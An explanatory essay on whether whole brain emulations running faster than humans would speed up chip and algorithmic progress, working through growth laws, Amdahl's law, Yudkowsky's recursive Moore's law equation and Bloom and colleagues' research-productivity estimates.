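# Would sped-up human minds shorten hardware and algorithmic progress?

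## Sped-up minds, growth laws and bottlenecks

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to run a particular human mind as software. A laboratory would scan a brain finely enough to record which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and a computer would then run a model that reproduces the brain's activity moment by moment. The result is called an upload or an emulation, which economists shorten to "em". None exists yet, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have reasoned about uploads for decades, partly because software, unlike a brain, runs faster on a faster computer.

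That property raises the question of how much sooner better computers and algorithms would arrive if the people who improve them could think a thousand or a million times faster while the world around them ran at its normal speed. These people spend much of their working time thinking. They spend the rest on things that faster thinking wouldn't speed up, such as waiting for a test to finish or for a factory to make a chip they have designed.

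The speed factor, s, is the number of years an upload lives through per calendar year. Subjective time is time as the upload experiences it, and calendar time is time as everyone else measures it. A subjective year takes a little under nine hours at s = 1,000 and about thirty seconds at s = 1,000,000. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* gives the same figure for the higher speed. To the upload, the outside world appears to slow down by the same factor, as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky point out in a passage quoted in Tomasik's *Sentience and clock speed* (2011). If an upload at s = 1,000 watched a coffee mug take half a second to fall to the floor, the fall would seem to last more than eight minutes. A twelve-hour overnight experiment would last sixteen subjective months at s = 1,000 and nearly fourteen subjective centuries at s = 1,000,000.

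### Where brain emulation stands

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces both the brain's outputs and the internal causal processes that produce them, at a chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or find none.

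Building a brain emulation takes a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of neural activity, and a computer model that combines the two. Progress so far has depended heavily on the animal's size.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, for some ten datasets | about half | brain and body together, basic behaviours |
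| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain, slowly | mostly single circuits |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | whole brain by volume, without resolving every cell | whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about a million | pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | hundreds | test runs with guessed wiring |

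Even the small animals have not been fully emulated. Nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and the worm still has no faithful working model, although biologists published its wiring in 1986. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, blames missing data. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has, but nobody has measured the values to put in the equations. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits at once.

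Learning is probably the most serious gap for an upload that is supposed to do research. A scientist who works through subjective years has to form memories, which requires connections between neurons to strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish as they do in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate computing needs from two reference models that lack such long-term changes, and they note that emulations of this kind could not form new memories.

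Forecasts are therefore imprecise. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same project, predicts emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. For humans, Schons guesses the late 2040s, with an error bar of twenty to fifty years, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also estimates "a few decades".

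In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a human upload running at ordinary speed (s = 1) would need between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. The range was so wide because nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation requires, which is still unknown. The more detailed of the two 2025 reference models, which divides each neuron into five electrical compartments, would need about 1.4 × 10^19. Nearly all of that is for updating some 170 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, 10,000 times a second at about eight operations per update. A model that updated a synapse only when a spike arrived would need far less.

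Large AI clusters already exceed that figure in theory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that xAI's 100,000-chip Colossus cluster could theoretically perform more than 10^20 low-precision operations per second. In practice, the chips spend most of their time fetching and storing data. The closest attempt so far at a human-scale run, by researchers at Fudan University in China, modelled 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that AI systems also use. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from a brain scan of one of their team. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, a speed factor of around 0.01.

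### How fast thought could run

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2008 essay on AI and global risk that physics would allow a mind to run about a million times faster than a human brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 150 metres per second, and light travels two million times faster. A synapse gives off some 15,000 attojoules of heat each time it operates (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), which is five million times the thermodynamic minimum of about 0.003 attojoules for erasing one bit at room temperature.

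A brain could run a million times faster than a human one without breaking any physical law, even at the same size and temperature. Signals would have to travel at about half the speed of light to cross the same distance in a millionth of the time. Heat output would rise from the human brain's 20 watts to 20 megawatts if each step used as much energy as it does now, but thermodynamics allows each step to use a millionth as much.

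A more cautious version starts from existing transistors, which switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a thousand sequential transistor operations for each neural spike and still gets thinking 10,000 times faster than a human's. The page adds that this comparison covers only transmitting a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and that it is not a prediction about detailed emulations.

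Both arguments give only physical limits, and a real machine would fall far short of them. The heat argument compares a synaptic event with erasing a single bit, but reproducing such an event surely takes more than one. If it took five hundred, the margin would shrink from a factor of five million to ten thousand. The signal argument requires a machine about as big as a brain. A signal crosses fifteen centimetres of brain in one millisecond along the fastest fibres. In a computer hall a hundred metres wide, where signals travel at about 200 million metres per second, the crossing takes half a microsecond, so the hall could be at most about 2,000 times faster than the brain, even if its chips computed instantly.

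A fast clock speed also does not guarantee fast thinking, because a chip that processes billions of connections in turn needs many clock cycles per thought. In a comment under the post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a reader estimates that a network of 175 billion connections, each with its own circuit, would run one to two million times faster than a brain but need 310,000 times the silicon area of an H100, a widely used AI chip. A human brain has about a thousand times more connections than this network.

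Writers on sped-up research mostly assume that minds run a thousand or a million times faster and ask what would follow. Proving that a millionfold speedup is achievable would not answer that question, because progress depends on more than the speed of thought.

### The growth law

Economists describe technical progress with a formula that links its pace to the work going into it. Charles Jones brought a version into growth theory in 1995. In the notation used from here on:

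g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, for instance the number of computations a dollar buys. Its growth rate, g, is the proportion by which A rises per calendar year. S is research effort, the amount of research work done in a field per calendar year, adjusted for skill. The constant θ only sets the scale.

The duplication exponent, λ, determines how much growth rises when more researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles growth. Below 1, growth less than doubles, because people working at the same time repeat each other's experiments and get in each other's way. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers raises growth by only 41 percent.

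The difficulty exponent, β, sets how quickly research gets harder as the technology advances. If β = 0, a given effort always yields the same percentage gain. If β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort produces, so research effort has to keep rising to keep growth steady. (Many papers use φ = 1 − β instead.) Economists have estimated the exponents for computer chips from decades of data.

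A speed-up can enter this law either as more research effort or as faster time. Suppose every researcher in a field runs at s = 1,000. If that counts as a thousand times more effort, growth rises by a factor of 1,000^λ, which is about 32 at λ = 0.5. But λ is a penalty for working in parallel without each other's results, and a fast researcher can read the outcome of one experiment before starting the next. If the whole field ran a thousand times faster, including its laboratories and machines, researchers would make the same progress per subjective year as before, so the growth rate per calendar year would be exactly a thousand times higher.

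Progress still slows as further improvements get harder to find. If β = 1, effort is constant and the first doubling of the technology takes two years at ordinary speed, the next takes four years and the one after that eight. With everything a thousand times faster, the first doubling takes about eighteen hours, and the first ten together take about two years. The technology is then at 1,024 times its starting level, but the next doubling again takes about two years, so the field is back to its old pace. Halving β would double the number of doublings before that happens. Progress would also be faster if effort kept growing.

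### Amdahl's law

Laboratories and machines would not in fact speed up along with the people. To see what that costs, split a project's calendar time into the part that shrinks when its people think faster, the thinking share p, and a remainder, 1 − p, that does not. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the remainder plus p/s for the thinking. The overall speed-up is the old time over the new:

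overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't be split among processors limits the gain from adding more of them. With p = 0.9 and s = 1,000, the new duration is 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of the original, so the project runs 9.9 times faster. Raising s to a million brings that to about 10, so the second thousandfold gain in thinking speed makes the project only about one percent faster.

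| Thinking share p | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project can speed up by at most 1/(1 − p), however large s is. With s = 1,000, a project that used to take a year can finish 500 times faster only if no more than about nine hours of that year were spent waiting.

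Fields differ widely in p. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) places theoretical mathematics, where human thinking speed has been almost the only limit on progress, at one end and high-energy physics and much of astronomy near the other. He suggests that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would mostly add to their frustration over limited telescope time.

The formula assumes that researchers never think while they wait and that p is constant. Real researchers think while an experiment runs, so a measured share of working hours is not necessarily p. They would also change how they work. If a night's wait felt like sixteen months, they would plan each experiment with great care and learn more from every result. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* goes further. Its title refers to a room in a Japanese cartoon where a year passes inside for every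 day outside, a speed factor of 365. The essay accepts that Amdahl's law limits what scientists could do in such a room, but argues that most of the drawbacks would not apply to an emulated brain or could be worked around. Whether that is right depends on how far extra thought can replace the other things research needs.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as with gas and electricity for heating a house. They are complements when each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. Thought and experiments are partly substitutes and partly complements. A chemist who thinks longer can replace some experiments with calculations, but eventually has to run the reaction to get the answer.

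Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula, research output is

Y = (p·T^ρ + (1 − p)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where T is the amount of thought, E the amount of experiment, and both start at 1. Put σ = 0.5, hold E fixed and raise T to s, and the formula turns into Amdahl's law exactly. Other values give very different answers from the same starting point. With p = 0.9 and a thousandfold increase in thought, output does not rise at all at σ = 0, where the two are pure complements. It rises 9.9 times at σ = 0.5, about 500 times at σ = 1 and about 800 times at σ = 2.

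For any σ below 1, the fixed input sets a ceiling, though sometimes one too high to reach in practice. With p = 0.9, the ceiling is tenfold at σ = 0.5 and a billionfold at σ = 0.9. Much of the disagreement about sped-up researchers is about the value of σ, which is hard to measure because nobody has yet observed a field in which thought became a thousand times more plentiful while experiments did not.

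### Faster, more and better minds

Discussions of machine intelligence often conflate three changes: faster minds, more minds, and higher-quality minds. The speed factor describes only the first.

More minds help with work that people can divide, but help much less where each step needs the result of the step before, a property that Yudkowsky calls serial causal depth. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He concludes that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, though he grants that he is judging from a distance and mostly does not know the fields involved. One of his illustrations is the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of over fifty thousand participants after four months. Kasparov was apparently reading the team's discussion forum, as Yudkowsky notes in a footnote,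 which weakens the example.

One upload at s = 1,000 can do most of what a thousand ordinary researchers do, by doing their tasks one after another. It can also follow a chain of reasoning that they could not divide among themselves. By the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the computing power, so a machine that can run one very fast upload could instead run many slow ones, if it has enough memory to hold them all.

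A better mind might see in old data what others missed and so need fewer experiments, which would raise p itself. A mind that is only faster would not necessarily do this. Yudkowsky imagines a person who cannot grasp linear algebra but has unlimited time, patience and paper tape. This person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, symbol by symbol, and still not understand linear algebra.

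## Chip engineers running on the chips they design

If uploads design the chips they run on, the speed factor is no longer fixed, because each generation of chips speeds up the people who design the next. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) worked out what this would do to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He assumed a doubling time of eighteen months and used "Moore's Law" loosely to mean any steady exponential improvement in computing.

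Yudkowsky wrote the post during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether machine intelligence could improve itself very quickly. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. A reader, Tim Tyler, had objected that chip engineers already use computers, so progress under Moore's Law already helps produce further progress. Yudkowsky answered by comparing engineers who use fast chips with engineers whose minds run on them.

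### Engineers who use faster computers

Yudkowsky thought that Intel's engineers in 2008 would have progressed at nearly the same rate with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 that were sealed so nobody could copy the design. The next doubling might take nineteen months with the old machines and seventeen with the new ones, instead of eighteen. He didn't think computing power was holding the engineers back, and he guessed that Intel spent far less on its own computers than on salaries and factories.

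He compares Intel to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. The bond raises his income once, by half a percent. If he instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvested four fifths of the interest, his holdings would compound at 4 percent a year.

Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and several readers of *Sustained Strong Recursion* tried. One argued that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and hardly notice the cost. Another reader, Jed, had spent two years in Intel's process engineering area, which develops manufacturing methods. He wrote that progress probably rises almost in proportion to computing power. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed. Engineers find those paths by simulating the chip's physics,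 and a better simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins. Intel couldn't simply replace fast processors with more slow ones, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and even harder to change.

When Yudkowsky asked for a rough number, Jed guessed that Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. But he cautiously assumed that new manufacturing processes would arrive no sooner, since developing them takes a lot of physical experimentation. These processes determine how many transistors fit on a chip, so Intel would mostly get more radical designs out of the same number of transistors. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't realized how heavily chip designers relied on physics simulations.

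People had been making Tyler's objection for years. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a futurists' mailing list, Kitchen (1996) pointed out that simulators, layout programs and design-rule checkers already made engineers more productive. On the same list, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Sullivan (1998) described using each chip to help design a faster one. By 2013 Yudkowsky himself had noted that engineers needed computers to design a processor with two billion transistors.

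Jed's account weakens Yudkowsky's reasoning more than his estimate. Better computers on the engineers' desks may indeed have changed Moore's Law little if it refers to transistor counts, but they may have changed it a lot if it refers to chip speed, which is what matters to an upload.

### The self-accelerating equation

Human engineers have always thought at the same speed, so the record of Moore's Law fits two descriptions equally well. Chip speed may double every eighteen calendar months, or every eighteen months of engineers' working time. Yudkowsky prefers the second description because chips improve through engineers' work, not the passage of calendar time. If the engineers were uploads running faster than human speed, the two descriptions would predict different rates of progress.

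The uploads start at ordinary speed, s = 1. After eighteen months they have chips twice as fast and move onto them. The next doubling takes eighteen subjective months, which is now nine calendar months, and the one after that takes four and a half. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... converges to 36 months, so the formula gives infinitely fast chips after three years.

This version makes the uploads wait for a full doubling before they get any benefit. In Yudkowsky's equation they benefit from every improvement at once. Let y be the subjective time that they have spent on research, in units chosen so that chip speed is e^y. Subjective time passes at the speed of the chips, so

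dy/dt = s = e^y

Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

As calendar time t approaches C, both y and chip speed, which is 1/(C − t), go to infinity. If the uploads start at y = 0, then C = 1. One unit of time is how long ordinary engineers need to make chips e times faster, which is 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. The explosion therefore comes after about 26 months instead of 36. Because the uploads speed up during the first doubling, it takes 13 months instead of 18, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

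| Speed factor reached | Months for ordinary engineers | Months for uploads, stepwise | Months for uploads, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 16 | 72 | 33.8 | 24.3 |
| 256 | 144 | 35.9 | 25.9 |
| 1,024 | 180 | 36.0 | 25.9 |
| no limit | never | 36 | 26.0 |

Yudkowsky then repeats his test with the sealed computers. If the uploads received chips from six doublings ahead, research would go 64 times faster in calendar time. He had expected human engineers to gain about 6 percent from similar computers.

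The infinity is an artefact, as he says, since known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in finite time. The equation becomes absurd well before that point. After twenty doublings, the uploads would run about a million times faster than people and would have to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips in under a minute.

Progress might also stall on the way. Yudkowsky imagines that ordinary engineers run into trouble in 2020 and make no progress until a breakthrough in 2030. They would have managed eight doublings between 2008 and 2020, so uploads who started in 2008 would meet the same obstacle at s = 256. The ten subjective years of work needed to overcome it would take them only two weeks of calendar time, though that is still longer than the three days in which the equation would otherwise have reached infinity. If the breakthrough never came, they would stay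 at s = 256 for good. If they had met the obstacle at the very start, at s = 1, it would have delayed them by ten calendar years.

### What the scenario takes for granted

To get this result, Yudkowsky places today's economy on its own chips and leaves everything else as it is. He assumes the following:

- Everyone on the planet is an upload on the newest chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. Customers living at ordinary speed would have little reason to replace their computers every few days.
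- Robots improve as fast as chips do, so the uploads' sensors and manipulators keep up with their thoughts.
- Chip technology hasn't yet reached any physical limit.
- Uploads get faster even if chips only gain more processors and each processor stays as fast as before. Brains do many things in parallel, so an upload can spread over more processors, but only until every part of it that can run in parallel already does.

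He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" for several reasons. As computing got cheaper, laboratories would run more researchers as well as faster ones, and they might pay extra for speed. Somebody would try to make the uploads smarter, and those uploads would then improve themselves. It's also unclear how a whole civilisation would move onto computers. All but the last of these reasons suggest that progress would be faster than the equation predicts, but it would be slower if any of the listed assumptions failed.

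The assumption about robots is probably the weakest. If sensors and manipulators set the pace, Yudkowsky replaces the equation with

dy/dt = R_sm(y)

Here y is the time the uploads have spent sensing and handling things, measured by how much their equipment can do, and R_sm is the speed of that equipment after y years of such work. If robots doubled in speed every six years instead of every eighteen months, the same calculation would put the explosion almost nine years away instead of a little over two. By the time the robots were twice as fast, the chips running the uploads would be sixteen times as fast, so each movement would seem to the uploads to take eight times as long as before.

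In 2013 Yudkowsky confirmed that sensors and manipulators had been improving more slowly than computers. In partial defence, he argued that nobody has had much reason to build very fast robots while slow human brains direct them, and that if robots became the bottleneck, investors would fund faster ones. But he conceded that new equipment takes much longer to build than new software takes to write, so waiting for experiments could still hold fast minds back.

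### How much of the exponential is needed

Versions of the argument are decades old. Yudkowsky (1996) argued in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a post to a futurist mailing list, that if computer power doubles every two subjective years, it becomes infinite four years after computers match human researchers. Solomonoff (1985) had reached a similar result in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, with more minds instead of faster ones.

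In Ray Solomonoff's model, society spends a fixed sum each year on machines that do computer science as well as people do. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the amount of computing a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = k · c

R is annual spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the entire human community in one year at the starting price. The constant k is 0.173, which makes the price of computing halve every four years if the community doesn't grow. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time falls to two years.

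The community becomes infinitely large after 4.6 years at R = 1, after 11.1 years at R = 0.1 and after 21.5 years at R = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He had least confidence in the steady fall in the price of computing, which had needed a new technology each time, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years of the R = 0.1 case.

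His model has no penalty for duplicated work, so it corresponds to λ = 1 in the growth law. In an afterthought, he suggested that even this was too pessimistic. He expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share information far more fully than human colleagues do.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how much the result depends on exponential progress. He began with what is in effect Yudkowsky's equation, in which knowledge, W, grows at a rate equal to computer speed, V, and V = e^W. He also tried a version in which humans keep contributing at a steady pace. In that version, computer speed looks like ordinary Moore's Law for a long time and then still goes to infinity.

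Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic" because it assumes that every discovery multiplies the benefit of all the others, as when a better sorting algorithm runs on a denser circuit. Many discoveries instead make earlier ones obsolete. He therefore weakened the link and found, to his surprise, that V = W² still produces an explosion. With V = W, growth is only exponential.

He narrowed the gap four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved

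dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0

and found that x goes to infinity at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 gives t = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 gives t = 100. Any exponent above 1 eventually leads to infinity, but one that is barely above 1 makes little difference for a long time. With an exponent of 1.01, x has grown about 38,000-fold by t = 10, compared with 22,000-fold under plain exponential growth. So the existence of an infinity in such a model says little about what would happen in the first few years.

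### Extrapolating the curve or modelling its causes

In 2001 Yudkowsky met the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had drawn a graph extending Moore's Law far into the future. The graph showed when a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, a thousand brains and a billion brains, all on one smooth trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend observed under human engineers past the point where minds a billion times more powerful could do the engineering.

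Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep Moore's Law going. He seemed to suggest that progress might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at it, which would leave the dates on his graph unchanged. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil answered on the spot and may have changed his position since.

Kurzweil's suggestion amounts to setting β = 1 in the growth law, so that for a fixed number of uploads the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty. Yudkowsky objects that such a steep rise in difficulty doesn't fit the past, because human engineers did not get any faster and each doubling would have taken them twice as long as the last. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if chip design suddenly became harder just when machines took it over.

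The past fits Kurzweil's suggestion better if the number of engineers was growing throughout, as Kitchen pointed out in 1996. Yudkowsky accepts that Intel's research effort grew exponentially, but says that computing power grew faster. If he is right, his conclusion survives, because effort that grew more slowly than computing power was enough to keep Moore's Law steady, and effort that grows as fast as computing power should accelerate it. The argument depends on how quickly chip research has been getting harder.

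The two men also disagreed about which kind of evidence to trust. Psychologists call a forecast based on similar past cases the outside view. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping give more realistic answers if they think about last year than if they picture this year's trips in detail. Economists have an opposing principle, the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that the known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had held only while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to cut unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Lucas argued that to predict a new policy's effect, economists should model what causes people to behave as they do.

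The Lucas critique implies that an eighteen-month doubling time observed with human engineers needn't hold for uploads. Yudkowsky illustrates this with minds running a million times faster than ours, which would experience as much time in 21 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. He asks whether anyone would still expect them to need eighteen months for their next generation of chips.

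Hanson took the outside view, though his choice of past cases also led him to expect an acceleration. In posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson looked at the four past jumps to much faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He concluded that after another such jump, output might double every week to month. He distrusted theories invented for the distant future, because "It is easy, way too easy" to make them up. He wanted to see a new concept work on familiar problems first.

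Yudkowsky replied that people who take the outside view choose different past cases and get different answers. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and a commenter on another forum chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish Yudkowsky's own equation. The Lucas critique gives a reason to doubt that the old curve would continue, but no way to work out the shape of the new one. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, claiming only that chips would improve much faster than before, and gave no numbers.

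Hanson objected more specifically that the equation leaves out most of what economists know about growth. He had raised this objection from the start. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered Yudkowsky's message by asking for a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, nevertheless called the argument the closest thing to a coherent case for explosive growth that he had seen.

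Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, answered that he had meant the scenario as an illustration and that nothing guaranteed chips would keep doubling every eighteen months. He still considered it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that were smarter as well as faster. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, replied that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, and that Yudkowsky would have to answer those criticisms before anyone accepted it as a lower bound.

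Hanson explained what was missing when he responded to Moravec's equations. Such exercises, wrote Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, try to reinvent fifty years of economic research. Growth depends on physical capital, technology, population, health, skills and other factors. A common way to model this is

dY/dt = F₁^a₁ · F₂^a₂ · F₃^a₃ · ...

where Y is output, each F is the amount of one factor and each exponent a is below 1. If one factor has an exponent of 0.3, a thousandfold increase in that factor alone makes output grow only eight times faster. But if the exponents add up to more than 1, increasing all the factors together brings rising returns. With four such factors, a tenfold increase in each makes output grow sixteen times faster. Hanson would therefore ask whether the factor that computers change is enough, given all the others, to produce rising returns overall.

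In Hanson and Yudkowsky's record of their 2008 debate, Hanson called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" and said it lacked the usual items of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky's list of assumptions provides a partial answer. If customers, investors, robots and factories all speed up with the researchers, no factor falls behind and the model doesn't need to track them separately. But Hanson's objection applies in full if any of them stays at ordinary speed.

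### The view from inside

The uploads would notice this acceleration only by observing the outside world, which would seem to them to have slowed down. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers a virtual society that uses all its extra computing power to speed up both its inhabitants and their surroundings. Nothing changes as measured by the society's own clocks. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a new generation of chips would still arrive every eighteen subjective months, and an engineer would see as many generations in a career as before.

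The computer scientist Marcus Hutter compares this to falling into a black hole, with the roles reversed. The falling astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer sees them slow down and never quite disappear. In the sped-up society, the inhabitants live through an endless future while only a finite time passes outside.

Hutter distinguishes this from speeding up only the thinkers, who would then have more time to reflect on each observation but would receive fewer observations per subjective year. He expects their decisions to improve, though perhaps only up to a point, since there may be a limit to how much anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information. Uploads in an ordinary laboratory would be in this position, and they would notice the speedup mostly as longer waits.

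### Why Yudkowsky lost interest in faster chips

Yudkowsky was already calling Moore's Law a red herring in 2008. He thought a scenario with faster minds left out the interesting part of the problem, smarter minds. Five years later, he wrote that he no longer expected Moore's Law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement of machine intelligence. He recalled going around at seventeen asking what happens once computers do the research.

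He gave two reasons, both about AI systems that can rewrite their own programs. He expected such a system to gain more from better algorithms than from better hardware. If it needed more computing power, it could spread onto existing machines much more quickly than a factory could produce a new generation of chips.

Uploads could also spread onto existing machines, but they would have a harder time improving their own algorithms, because people could build an upload without understanding how the brain thinks. Better chips might therefore matter for longer for uploads than for an AI. Yudkowsky expected an AI to invest in new chips only if it ran out of other ways to improve before it could design molecular machines that would make large factories unnecessary.

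## A thousandfold speed-up applied to the research behind Moore's law

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagreed about how quickly chip research gets harder, and neither had measured it. Four economists later measured it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind each. They found that keeping Moore's law going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their figures let us put numbers into the growth law and work out what a thousandfold speed-up would do.

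### Measuring the effort

Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. That is 41 percent a year compounded annually, or 35 percent as a continuous rate, the form used in the growth law. They treated the rate as constant for the whole period and noted that any recent slowdown would only strengthen their result.

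Effort is harder to measure, because nobody keeps a count of the world's chip researchers. Bloom and colleagues added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They included once-famous firms such as Fairchild, since leaving them out would have made early effort look too small. Then they divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Dividing by a wage also roughly adjusts for talent, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total.

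Between 1971 and 2014, this measure of research effort rose 18-fold, or about 7 percent a year, while transistor counts kept growing at 35 percent a year. The same amount of research therefore produced one-eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971.

The difficulty exponent follows from these two rates. In the growth law, g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β), growth stays steady only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. This means that

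β = λ · (growth rate of S) / (growth rate of A)

With λ = 1, β is 7/35, or 0.2, so each doubling of the transistor count makes the next one about 15 percent harder. Chip research has been getting harder much too slowly for rising difficulty to cancel out faster minds, as Kurzweil suggested it might. That would require β = 1, where each doubling makes the next one twice as hard.

Chips have nearly the lowest β of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied with this method. Only one of their two measures for cotton is lower, and in that case research productivity rose. β is 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. The productivity of chip research has nevertheless fallen by 7 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, because chips have gone through so many doublings. Demand for better chips grew so quickly that firms found it worth paying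 for ever more research.

The series on spending ends in 2014, but chip progress has continued at a similar pace since, at least by one measure. The research group Epoch AI calculated that the computing performance buyers of AI chips got for each dollar rose by 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the same rate in November 2026. The comparable 41 percent for Moore's law, given above, lies inside that interval. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

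Performance per dollar depends not only on transistor count but also on the seller's profit margin and how well the design suits AI work, so the figure can't simply replace the 35 percent in the calculation. If it did, and if research effort has kept growing at 7 percent, β would barely change, to about 0.18.

### Twenty doublings

Suppose that the number of chip researchers stays constant and they all run at speed s. For now, suppose also that everything else they need keeps up with them. Let A start at 1, with growth at its present rate g₀. Growth then falls as A rises:

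dA/dt = s · g₀ · A^(1−β)

Dividing by A^(1−β) and integrating gives (A^β − 1)/β = s · g₀ · t. After n doublings A is 2^n, so the time they take is

t = (2^(βn) − 1) / (β · g₀ · s)

Twenty doublings (n = 20) amount to about a millionfold improvement. With β = 0.2, 2^(βn) is 2^4, or 16, so the twenty doublings take 15/(0.2 × 0.35), or about 214 years, at ordinary speed. The first takes 2.1 years and the twentieth nearly 30. At a thousandfold speed-up (s = 1,000), all twenty take 78 days, with the first taking 19 hours and the last eleven days.

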